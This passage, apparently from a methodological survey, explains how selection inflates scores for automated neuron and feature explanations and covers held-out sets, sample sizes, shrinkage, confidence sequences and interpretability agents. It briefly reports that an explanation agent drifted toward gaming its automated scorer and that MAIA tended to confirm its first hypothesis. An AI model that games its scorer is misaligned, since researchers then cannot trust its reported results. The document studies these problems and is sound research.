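5. Score the winner once on examples from the third group (the held-out set) and publish the result, whatever it is.

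The held-out examples didn't influence the choice, so whichever candidate wins, its expected held-out score is its true score, just as it would be for a candidate picked in advance. This is exact for averages such as accuracy. Correlation and IoU are slightly biased in small samples, but selection doesn't cause that bias.

In the earlier example with 16 candidates and 100 examples, the winner scores 0.778 on the selection set and would average 0.736 on a held-out set, so a drop of about four points is normal and doesn't mean the search went wrong.

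The comparison makes sense only if the two sets are built the same way. If each contains a unit's 20 strongest passages, but one set is drawn from ten times as many documents, that set will have stronger activations. The score could then change for reasons unrelated to luck.

The guarantee covers only a single explanation named in advance. Suppose the researcher rescores the top four candidates on the held-out set and reports the best result. If the four are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3.2 points, the reported score will be too high by 0.032 × 1.03, or 3.3 points, on average, which is most of the original 4.2-point overstatement. The researcher can avoid this by publishing all four scores, or by treating the second round as part of the search and drawing a fourth set. Revising an explanation after seeing its held-out score causes the same problem.

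The researcher should split the data by document rather than by token. Suppose a unit responds to surnames, and many of the passages that activate it most strongly come from one long article about a footballer. With a split by token, the explanation "mentions of this footballer" could score best on some of those passages and then pass the held-out test on others from the same article. Web corpora also contain many copies of the same text, so the researcher should remove near-duplicates before splitting the data.

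The number of tokens also overstates the effective size of the test. If errors on tokens in the same passage have correlation ρ, then m tokens from that passage are equivalent to only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 25 passages of 64 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,600 tokens are equivalent to about 220 independent ones.

### How many held-out examples to use

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size for any score that averages independent results between 0 and 1. The chance that the average of n results misses the true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

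n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, the researcher needs ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 examples, which rounds up to 738. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same formula to plan experiments that test explanations by altering a model's internal activity.

The normal approximation gives a smaller number, 1.96² × p(1 − p)/ε², where p is the true accuracy. This is 385 examples at an accuracy of 0.5 and 289 at 0.75. The approximation is more realistic for planning a test of several hundred examples, but it can fail badly on small tests. If a scorer is right on all 25 examples, the usual normal interval has zero width, whereas Hoeffding's runs from 0.73 to 1.

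Many pipelines use far fewer examples than either formula requires. The margins below treat each passage as one right-or-wrong answer, although some of these tests produce a number for every token.

| Test | Passages per explanation | Hoeffding margin | Normal margin at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulations, upper figure | 10 | ±0.43 | ±0.27 |
| *SAEBench* | 14 | ±0.36 | ±0.23 |
| Neuronpedia's stored snippets | 25 | ±0.27 | ±0.17 |
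| Detection, in Paulo and colleagues | 200 | ±0.10 | ±0.06 |
| Hoeffding's requirement for ±0.05 | 738 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |

A small held-out test gives an unbiased estimate, but any single estimate can be far off. In Hu and Tang's experiments on rewritten prompts, scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 unused items removed the bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

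A small test can be enough when a researcher reports only the average score of many units. With 1,000 units, errors on individual units largely cancel out, so even 14 examples per unit can give a precise average. A claim about one named unit needs the larger test.

Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers normally run simulation scoring on few examples because it is expensive. A final test can use more examples because it covers only the winner. Scoring one explanation on 738 examples takes about as many judgements as scoring 25 candidates on 30 examples each. Paulo and colleagues also describe a much cheaper method that compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages. It costs about $50 to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each. They suggest using such methods for quick iteration. This would leave more of the budget for testing the winner with a better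 scorer.

The required sample size can depend heavily on the metric. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives error bounds for several scores used with labelled concepts. For AUC, the bound depends on how often the concept appears. A margin of ±0.05 takes about 2,950 examples if the concept is in half of them, and about 75,000 if it is in 1%. For IoU, the bound counts only inputs where the unit is on or the concept is present, so adding other inputs does not tighten it.

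Accuracy stabilized fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but it isn't necessarily the best choice for rare concepts. One of their simulated units is on for 5% of inputs, and the concept appears in 0.1%. The concept's accuracy is 0.951, while a rule that always predicts the unit is off gets 0.950, so a researcher could measure the concept's accuracy very precisely and still learn almost nothing about the explanation.

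These sample sizes are valid only if the researcher fixes the number of examples in advance. Someone who checks the score after every batch and stops when it looks good has more chances to get a high score by luck. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the score. The simplest one spreads the 5% risk over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 738 examples from ±0.05 to about ±0.11.

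A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next result will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, there is at most a 5% chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold, so the method rules out any value for which it does. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. For example, showing that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took 64 runs instead of 1,141. Reductions this large depended on scores close to 1, where results hardly vary. The reduction would be much smaller for an explanation with an accuracy of 0.75.

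### When examples or scorer calls are scarce

Some features are active in too few passages to fill three sets. Researchers can then correct the winner's score using the selection data alone. Berman and colleagues review the main methods for randomized experiments. The table shows their results on the 16-candidate example, in which the winner's true accuracy averages 0.736. The figures come from the same normal model as before.

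| Method | Average estimate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.778 | A clear winner |
| New held-out set | 0.736 | More examples, scored for the winner only |
| Cross-fitting | 0.729 | Two comparable halves |
| Shrinkage | 0.736 | A good estimate of the reliability ratio |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.744 | Candidates that aren't close to tied |
| Conditional inference | Depends on the runner-up | A known error distribution and a clear lead |

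**Cross-fitting** splits the examples into halves A and B. The researcher picks a winner on A and scores it on B, then picks a winner on B and scores it on A, and averages the two scores. Every example is used for both choosing and scoring, but no winner is scored on the examples used to choose it. If the two winners are different explanations, the average isn't the score of either one. The average also slightly underestimates the score of the winner picked on the full set, because a choice based on 50 examples is worse than one based on 100.

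Choosing an explanation on one half of the data and scoring it on the other similarly makes the result worse, by about 0.7 points on average, if the researcher publishes the explanation chosen on that half. Berman and colleagues find that reserving data for evaluation increases regret for this reason. It's therefore better to choose on all the available selection data when the only goal is a good explanation.

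**Shrinkage** moves the winner's score towards the candidates' average by multiplying its lead over that average by the reliability ratio. When Hu and Tang applied it to prompts chosen on 16 examples, the gap between the winners' average score and their held-out average fell from 5.0 points to 0.6. But the ratio estimated from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so it's better to pool many units when estimating it.

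Shrinkage assumes that the candidates come from a common distribution, and it can correct too much if one is far better than the rest. The usual formula also assumes that each candidate has its own sample, as in a medical trial. When explanations are scored on shared examples, the formula should use each candidate's own error instead of the full standard error. In the example, the scores have a spread of 4.4 points, which is less than the full standard error of 4.6. With the usual formula, the estimated difference between candidates would therefore be zero, and the winner's score would shrink to 0.70.

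**The bootstrap** imitates the search on resampled data. The researcher draws documents with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, finds the winner on that set, and records how much higher it scores there than on the original data. The average difference over many repetitions estimates the bias. If the scorer's predictions were logged, this takes computing time but no new scorer calls.

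The ordinary version corrects too little when candidates are close, because it treats their measured differences as real. In the example, it removes about 3.4 of the 4.2 points. If all 16 candidates were equally good, it would remove about 4.0 of 5.7 points. Modified versions can handle ties, but Berman and colleagues found that the results of these versions depended heavily on a setting for which theory gives little guidance.

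**Conditional inference** accounts for the fact that the winner had to outscore the runner-up. It estimates the winner's true score as the value for which the observed score would be the median, given that condition. Suppose the winner scores 0.78 and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The estimate stays at 0.78 if the runner-up scored 0.70, but falls to about 0.72 if the runner-up scored 0.77, and to about 0.43, which is absurd, if the runner-up scored 0.778. Confidence intervals can also become infinitely long in near-ties. Berman and colleagues describe a hybrid version that prevents this by limiting the estimate to a range wide enough to cover every candidate.

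A researcher can also skip the correction and widen the margin to cover all the candidates at once. With K candidates, the calculation replaces δ with δ/K. Yan and colleagues prove that the resulting margin holds for whichever concept wins, provided the list of concepts is finite and the examples are independent. For accuracy, a margin of ±0.05 then requires 1,293 examples with 16 candidates and 5,430 with 15.4 billion, the number of formulas in the Broden search. The increase is small because the required number of examples grows with the logarithm of K. This method gives a valid lower limit for the winner's true score, but the winner's measured score is still too high on average.

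In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting had the least bias when two treatments were equally good, and the uncorrected score was best when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Rival explanations are usually closer to equally good. For example, accuracies of 0.75 and 0.72 differ by only about 0.07 standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer. A simulation based on a commercial testing platform used differences of 0.04 to 0.08 and up to ten options. In it, cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few options. Shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error with few options, and the bootstrap did better as the number grew.

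These results come from simulations of randomized experiments, not from explanation scores. If a search has logged its predictions over many units, shrinkage seems the best substitute for a held-out set, because it keeps the winner chosen on the full data and can estimate its one important input from all the units together.

### Explanations that are too close to separate

Scoring the winner on held-out data corrects its published score but doesn't improve the choice of explanation. If the search picked the second-best explanation, the held-out set gives an unbiased score for that explanation. Hu and Tang tried a stricter rule for prompts. They chose a rewrite using half the examples and accepted it only if it also beat the existing prompt on the other half. Over complete runs, this did no better than accepting the highest-scoring rewrite.

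To find out whether two explanations can be told apart, the researcher should compare them on the same examples. Only the examples on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose one explanation scores 0.78 and another 0.76 on 100 examples, and they disagree on 14, with the first right on eight and the second on six. The standard error of the difference is about √0.14/√100, or 3.7 points, so the two-point lead has a margin of error of about ±7 points. Reducing that margin to ±2 points would take about 1,340 examples.

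With many candidates, it makes sense to report every explanation that could plausibly be the best:

1. Find the highest score on the selection set.
2. For each other candidate, calculate the standard error of its difference from the leader on the shared examples.
3. Keep every candidate within a set number of standard errors of the leader. For 16 candidates, 2.7 gives approximately 95% confidence.

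The truly best explanation drops off the list only if one of its 15 rivals beats it by more than 2.7 standard errors through luck. Each rival has about a 1 in 300 chance of doing so, so the chance that any of them does is no more than 5%. In the 16-candidate case, with 100 examples, the cut-off is about 12 points below the leader, so the list would typically include all but two or three candidates. With 400 examples, it would include about half. This means 100 examples are usually too few to single out one label per unit.

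Yan and colleagues produce such a list for labelled concepts by repeating the search on resampled images. The list has a guaranteed probability of including the true concept, but only if that concept was among the candidates.

The researcher should then read the explanations on the list. If they are paraphrases, one can represent them all. If their meanings differ, the researcher should look for inputs on which their predictions differ, such as a ball pit in a dining room in La Rosa and Gilpin's example. A few dozen such inputs can distinguish two explanations better than hundreds of random ones, but a score on those inputs would no longer represent the unit's ordinary activity.

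### When the scorer repeats its mistakes

A held-out score still includes any mistake the scorer makes on every sample and any help from cues built into the examples. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how serious this can be in another field, the design of rules for assigning treatments, discounts or places to people. Analysts often fit a model to past data, use it to design a new rule, and then use the same type of model to predict how well the rule would work. Of the 55 papers on such rules that they found in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their rules this way.

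One of their examples has no random noise. In a version with illustrative figures, an outcome rises steadily until a treatment reaches 99% of its maximum strength, then falls to zero at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line is accurate almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak outcome, but it implies that full strength is best and predicts 99.5% of the peak there, when the real outcome is zero. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and wrongly confirm the gain.

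The estimated value of a rule is its true value plus the model's average error on the decisions the rule makes. Splitting the data makes the random part of that error average zero. The fixed part remains, and the search tends to pick decisions where it is positive. A second example shows that this can happen even when the model family includes the truth, because regularization creates fixed errors by pulling uncertain estimates towards zero.

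Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 locations, with outcomes set so that no placement rule could raise overall employment. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60% when it used the model that had guided the placements, or refitted that model to resampled versions of the same data. This is strong evidence against those practices, but the case against evaluation on fully separate data depends on the two constructed examples.

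Researchers can check an explanation scorer's predictions against recorded activations, whereas nobody can check the refugee model's predictions of what would have happened in a city where the person never lived. A held-out accuracy of 0.74 is therefore a sound estimate of how well this scorer predicts this unit from this text. Bastani and colleagues note that standard corrections work when there are finitely many options and each one's average is unbiased, as is the case here.

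The problem returns when someone treats the score as a measure of how well the explanation would inform a person. The scorer then stands in for a human reader, and it may consistently read some texts too generously. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes the extreme case, in which an explainer could use an uninterpretable code, or a concept it has misunderstood, and still get a high score if the scorer shares the misunderstanding. The paper recommends using different models to write and score explanations.

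The size of the effect in real searches is unknown, but the earlier model gives a rough idea. Suppose the 16 candidates' value to a human reader has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the scorer's fixed errors have a standard deviation of 2 points across candidates. With 100 selection examples, the winner scores 8.6 points above the average, of which about 3.3 points are real, 3.8 are chance and 1.5 are fixed scorer error. A held-out test with the same scorer removes the 3.8 points but leaves the 1.5. Choosing on 1,600 examples would reduce the chance part to 0.3 points but increase the fixed part to 1.9, because with less noise the fixed errors have more influence on which candidate wins.

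Some vision methods are closer to the refugee case. They use a model such as SigLIP to estimate whether a concept is in an image, so the concept labels are predictions. If the same model also helped write the explanations, its mistakes can make a wrong explanation appear to match the unit on every new set of images.

A scorer that agrees well with human raters on average, over typical first drafts, could still misjudge the unusual wording that wins a large search. The models in Bastani and colleagues' examples had a similar problem: they were accurate on ordinary data but wrong in the places the search led to.

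A researcher can test for this on a random sample of units. People judge each unit's winner and a randomly chosen losing candidate on the same held-out examples, without knowing which is which. If the winner's average lead is six points with the automatic scorer and two with people, much of the apparent improvement is specific to the scorer. A second language model would be a cheaper judge than people, but it may have learned the same misunderstandings as the scorer from similar training text.

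## Searches that revise explanations after seeing scores

Some systems use the score of one explanation when writing the next. The formula for the winner's overstatement assumes that luck on the scoring examples does not affect which candidates a system generates. These systems break that assumption, so the formula can no longer correct the final score.

### Why the number of comparisons is no longer well defined

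If an explainer writes ten candidate explanations before seeing any scores, the search involves ten comparisons, because the same ten would have existed whatever they scored. Suppose instead that the explainer writes one explanation, learns that it was right on 71 of 100 examples, and uses that result to write the next. If the score had been 68, the next explanation might have been different. The log contains only the explanations that were written, but those that would have followed other scores could also have been selected as the best.

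We can put an upper limit on the number of explanations a search could have produced. A test on 100 examples has 101 possible scores. If the explainer's random choices are fixed in advance and it learns only the latest score in each round, there are about 10¹⁸ different explanations it could write across all possible ten-round searches. A Hoeffding margin that covers every candidate is ±0.17 for a fixed list of ten and ±0.48 for all 10¹⁸, which is too wide to be useful. This is a worst case, since a real explainer would often write the same explanation after a score of 70 as after a 71. The right number of candidates is somewhere between ten and 10¹⁸, and the log isn't enough to determine it.

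Feedback can also raise scores more than picking the best of a list. Suppose a program writes 25 worthless yes-or-no rules and scores them on the same 100 examples. It then builds a 26th rule that takes a majority vote of the first 25, reversing the answers of any rule that scored below half. The 26th rule would score about 0.66 on those examples and 0.50 on new ones. The best of 26 worthless rules written without feedback would average only about 0.60 on the original examples. An agent that combines the parts of earlier explanations that scored well does something similar, though less efficiently.

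### How interpretability agents decide to stop

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for running experiments on a unit. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that explains neurons in vision models. MAIA can look up the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text, edit images, and measure the neuron's response. After each experiment, it revises a list of hypotheses and plans the next test.

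MAIA's instructions require it to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and to answer only when several experiments have made it confident. They set no numerical threshold for confidence. The experiment log can also include an instruction to continue if activations are still below a threshold set by the tool for finding the images that most activate the neuron. Because this rule prolongs the search only when activations are low, the agent may stop with the wrong explanation if the image generator adds an unrequested object and the neuron responds to it.

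Another instruction allows the agent to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. Taken literally, this prevents a revision when an image that should activate the neuron fails to do so, which is when a revision is needed. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples, but they don't test whether this instruction contributes to these problems. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* also reports that the agent sometimes wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis. To limit the bias, the team gave MAIA a tool that uses a separate copy of the language model to describe the images without knowledge of earlier experiments. The copy can describe results impartially, but MAIA still chooses which experiments to run and when to stop.

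The published evaluation avoids most of this problem because it uses new images. GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should or should not activate each neuron according to its description, and the team measured the neuron's response to those images. MAIA's descriptions did better than those of MILAN, an older system that describes neurons from a fixed set of images, and often matched those of human experts. On 85 artificial neurons that the team built with known behavior, human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to an expert's 53% of the time. So MAIA's descriptions are useful on average despite the bias. But this evaluation doesn't protect someone who relies on the agent's own experiments as evidence about a single neuron.

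Later systems changed the stopping rule or the way experiments run. *AnyBottle* (2026) tells its version of MAIA to conclude after 25 rounds and to prefer one to three prompts or edits at a time. The cap limits the search, but the agent can still stop early when the results look good. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), the agent can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. This makes the number of experiments a poor measure of how much the agent tested, so a log should include counts of all the images and scores the agent received.

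Parkhamchuk and Payne, members of the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, built an agent that explains sparse-autoencoder features using the activation and scoring tools in EleutherAI's delphi software. The agent can write sentences to test a hypothesis, including some meant to disprove it, and can request a detection or fuzzing score at any time. The workflow ends by testing how broadly the explanation applies, but their overview gives no limit on the number of revisions.

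For one feature, the agent ran five rounds of hypothesis tests, then tried 45 rewordings in a row without investigating the feature further, for a gain of 2%. Luck could easily produce a gain of that size. In the earlier example with 100 scoring examples, if the errors of any two paraphrases are correlated at 0.9, the best of 45 equally good paraphrases would score about 3.2 points above their average. In several other runs, the agent found a correct explanation partway through and then revised it into a worse one.

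The agent's scores on 27 features averaged 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for delphi's one-step explanations and 67.6% for explanations by human experts. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both automated methods. If the script's reported scores were the same ones it used to choose the results, some of its advantage is due to the winner's curse.

Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer. They believe the expert explanations were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply because they accounted for weak activations and edge cases. For example, an expert explanation that covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59% on detection, while delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The experts scored nearly as well as the agent on a measure that compares numerical representations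 of texts (85.9% against 87.5%), so almost all of their deficit came from the two tests in which a language model applies the explanation. These results support the claim about the scorer, but the sample is small, and the case for the experts' accuracy rests mainly on the researchers' own criteria.

### Evidence from prompt optimization

Hu and Tang's experiments on prompts provide the best measurements of what happens when a search reuses its test. In their main study, which used Qwen models, the search ran for 20 rounds and scored four rewrites of the instruction per round, always on the same selection set. It replaced the current instruction whenever the best rewrite scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. The researchers ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times, and wrote down their hypotheses before starting.

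With 16 selection examples, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the combination. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The next table shows how this inflation grew, in points, over a run, after subtracting the starting instruction's inflation.

| Reused selection examples | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
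| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

With 16 examples, more than half of the inflation appeared within three rounds. Growth may have slowed afterwards because the current instruction had won partly by luck on these examples, so a rewrite had to beat a score that was already too high. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in but didn't isolate it as the cause. Rewrites accepted after an earlier replacement overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points given by the formula for fresh examples. If lock-in is the cause, adding up the formula's predictions for every accepted revision would overestimate the total inflation, while using its prediction for one round would often underestimate it.

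When the starting point is already good, nearly all of the reported improvement can be false. Loops that began with a competent instruction and used 16 examples reported gains of 12.5 points on sorting questions and 14.1 on sorting bank messages, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions after examining failures, reported gains of 25 points on both tasks when it started from its own best program, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These runs are the closest parallel to an agent that keeps revising a correct explanation.

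Small selection sets inflated the reported score more consistently than they worsened the instructions. On question sorting, the smaller Qwen2.5 model gained 24.2 points with 256 examples and 13.7 with 16. But for the same scoring budget, GEPA's real gains were no better with the larger set, perhaps because the small set let it try about ten times as many programs.

These results come from prompt optimization, and searches for explanations could do better or worse. They could do worse if the agent sees which scoring passages it got wrong, because it can then write details of those passages into its next explanation. The model in the main study learned from failures in a separate pool of examples and never saw the selection set.

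### Stricter rules for accepting a revision

A natural response is to accept a revision only if the evidence for it is strong. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with greedy acceptance, using 16 selection examples:

- A threshold based on how often rewrites had helped in a pilot study ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance in held-out accuracy, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1.
- The split-half confirmation rule described earlier ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2.
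- A conventional significance test gave up 7.4 points of real gain on question sorting with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

The significance test reduced score inflation. For the smaller model on question sorting, the final score was 5.9 points too high, compared with 17.3 under greedy acceptance. But the test accepted only two rewrites in eight runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 22. The test's error rate applies to one candidate chosen in advance and scored on fresh examples, but the system tested the best of four candidates on examples it had already used.

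None of the three rules improved complete runs, so there is little reason to expect a stricter threshold to fix an explanation search that reuses a small test. The reported score needs a separate check whichever rule the search uses.

### A final set that the search never reads

The simplest remedy is to split the passages into three sets and hold out the third until the search ends. If an agent runs the search, the researcher has to store the held-out set where none of the agent's tools, including the scoring tool, can access it. Scoring the starting and last explanations once on that set then shows how much the revisions helped.

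Hu and Tang measured how well this works over 151 runs with 16 selection examples, and the average real gain was 6.2 points. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which is a typical size for the error in a single run.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Error in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the search | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
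| 16 untouched examples | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched examples | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched examples | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 untouched examples used a tenth of the search's scoring budget and removed the average bias, but the error in a single run was still nearly as large as the average gain. Shrinkage had little bias overall, but its error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across combinations of model and task. Shrinkage corrects differences between candidates in one round, but the chance gains that accumulate on a reused set raise all the candidates' scores together.

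An agent's developers can also overfit to its test. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised their agent's instructions, its explanations came to resemble delphi's because that style scored better. A fair test of the finished agent therefore needs units that its developers didn't use to improve it, as well as new passages.

### Holdouts that give limited feedback

Sometimes a search needs guidance from held-out data before it ends. Two methods from 2015 allow this by restricting what the search learns.

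*The ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, presents a method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the best reported score by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If the step is 0.05 and the best reported score is 0.70, the method reports 0.70 for explanations that score 0.72 or 0.74. For one that scores 0.77, it reports 0.75, which becomes the new best. An agent that saw only these reported scores could not have learned anything from 45 rewordings that improved the score by two points.

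This works because a search that gets less feedback can reach fewer explanations. If the only feedback from 100 examples were whether each revision was better, ten rounds could lead to at most 1,023 different explanations instead of 10¹⁸. The margin that covers them all would fall from ±0.48 to ±0.23.

*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, uses two sets of examples: a training set that the analyst can study freely and a holdout that only the software can read. The software compares each explanation's scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The software also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it hard to work out the answer to any single holdout example from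 the replies. When the budget runs out, the software stops returning scores.

Both methods need large holdouts for their guarantees to be useful. Blum and Hardt's error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many. Many explanation tests use 10 to 200 passages, which is too few, so it makes more sense to save the holdout for one final score.

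### Confidence sequences

The intervals mentioned earlier, which stay valid however often the researcher checks a score, are called confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives one interval after each new example, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true score.

The simplest version in Asiaee's work gives the interval after n examples an error allowance of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

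and uses δₙ in Hoeffding's formula in place of δ. The allowances add up to δ, however long the test runs.

The betting version described earlier gave narrower intervals in Asiaee's experiments. For each possible true score m, the gambler's money is:

money after n examples = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

Here Y is the result on one example, from 0 to 1, and λ is a bet chosen before seeing that result. The method rules out m if the money ever reaches 20. With m = 0.90 and the largest bet Asiaee allows, 0.5, each right answer multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, and 62 right answers in a row take it past 20. More examples are needed when some answers are wrong. Showing that an explanation with a true accuracy of 0.75 scores above 0.70 would take nearly 500 examples on average, even with the best fixed bet.

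A confidence sequence remains valid when a researcher repeatedly checks the score of one fixed explanation, but not when the researcher revises the explanation and continues with the same examples, because the new wording may reflect luck in the results so far. One way to cover revisions is to test each explanation only on examples drawn after the explainer wrote it, and to divide the error allowance among explanations in the same way as among looks. The tenth explanation would then get an allowance of 0.0003 instead of 0.05. If the researcher tested it once on 738 new examples, its Hoeffding margin would be ±0.077 instead of ±0.05. This margin holds however the search produced the explanation, but every revision requires new examples.

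### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (July 2026) is a method for evaluating claims about what happens when researchers alter a network's internal activity. It combines confidence sequences with a way to concentrate a test on likely failures.

Before the test, the researcher specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of alterations and a score between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average score over those distributions. These choices can matter more than sampling error. One experiment removed half the units in one layer of a small digit-recognition network, then swapped activations between images in both the original and the smaller network. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

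In mixture sampling, the researcher draws a share 1 − α of the tests from the target distribution Π and a share α from a second distribution that favours suspected failures. The researcher then multiplies each result by a weight, the test's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or about 1.43 when α = 0.3, because the mixture includes a share 1 − α of Π.

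To illustrate the weighting, suppose 1% of the target passages contain the word "stop", and a text explanation is right on half of those and on all the others. Its true accuracy is 0.995. If the second distribution contains only "stop" passages and α is 0.3, they make up 30.7% of the sample, and unweighted accuracy would be about 0.85. Each "stop" passage gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or 0.033, and every other passage gets 1.43. The weighted average is again 0.995, but the researcher has seen many more failures than they would have by sampling only from the target distribution.

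Sampling for failures is more useful for finding where an explanation fails than for confirming a high score. It can slow confirmation, which took 131 runs instead of 64 in one of Asiaee's tests.

**Betting sequences.** The 10- to 30-fold saving mentioned earlier also held for a language model. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested a circuit of 13 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The betting sequence needed 102 runs to show that restoring these heads recovered at least 90% of a behaviour, while the simplest confidence sequence needed 1,875. In simulations with repeated looks, the betting intervals contained the true value between 93% and 100% of the time. Asiaee describes this coverage as at or above the promised level, but 93% would be slightly below the 95% used in the main experiments.

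The experiments covered causal claims about circuits in GPT-2 Small and simplified versions of a small digit classifier. They did not include text explanations. The mathematics carries over if the researcher can meet several conditions:

- The target is a stated collection of passages, with a known probability of drawing each one. Without these probabilities, the researcher can't calculate the weights.
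- The score is an average of separate results between 0 and 1. Detection accuracy qualifies. Balanced accuracy needs one sequence for activating passages and another for non-activating ones, each with half of the error allowance. Correlation, AUC and IoU aren't simple averages of this kind and need other methods.
- Each passage is an independent draw, which in practice means one passage per document.
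- The explanation, scorer and scorer prompt stay fixed throughout the test.

An agent like MAIA could also use the method in its original causal form. The researcher would specify a distribution of image edits, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, and score each edit 1 if the neuron's response changed as the explanation predicts. The edits would have to come from that distribution or from a mixture with known probabilities. If the agent chose edits freely, the average score would reflect its choices instead of the neuron's behaviour over the specified distribution.

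## Testing the winner against a null that repeats the search

A held-out score estimates how good the winning explanation is, but the same search might have found something equally good in pure noise. Checking this requires a null baseline, which is the set of best scores the search gets when there is nothing to find. Some papers report an ordinary p-value instead, but that assumes someone chose the explanation before looking at the data, so it makes the winner of a search look more surprising than it is.

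### An ordinary p-value after 1,000 comparisons

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) describes INVERT, a method for labelling units in image classifiers. INVERT calculates an AUC for every concept in a labelled dataset and keeps the one with the highest. It then applies a Mann–Whitney test, which gives the probability that an unrelated concept would have an AUC at least as far from 0.5.

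The main dataset is 50,000 ImageNet images, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. Another 473 labels cover broader categories such as "motor vehicle". Suppose a unit's activity is pure noise and only the 1,000 classes are candidates. The standard error of one class's AUC depends on how many images have the concept (n₁) and how many don't (n₀):

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)) = √(50,001 / (12 × 50 × 49,950)) ≈ 0.041

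The highest of 1,000 such AUCs averages 0.63, about 3.24 standard errors above 0.5. The Mann–Whitney test gives an AUC of 0.63 a p-value of about 0.001, which is roughly what we should expect for the best of 1,000 scores on pure noise. About 92% of noise units would have a winner with p below 0.005, and practically all would have one below 0.05.

Bykov and colleagues illustrate the test on one unit of a vision transformer. An explanation they label as poor has a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's explanations have p-values below 0.005. This contrast proves little, because INVERT's explanations were selected for high AUC and the poor one was not. They also report that every INVERT explanation in their later figures is significant at 0.05, but a search of this size would find explanations that pass that threshold even in noise. They do not correct for the number of concepts in the main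 text or the appendix.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With 1,000 classes, the winner's p-value must be below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This threshold corresponds to 4.06 standard errors and an AUC of about 0.67. The correction is still valid when candidates overlap, but it is then stricter than necessary.

Some of INVERT's labels pass easily. For one unit in ResNet18, the method returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" with an AUC of 0.96. The formula covers about 150 images, so the standard error is 0.024, which puts the AUC more than 19 standard errors above chance. There are about 100 billion ways to write a three-concept formula from these labels and their negations. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would put the threshold at only 0.67 for a formula covering this many images,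 so luck can't explain the label.

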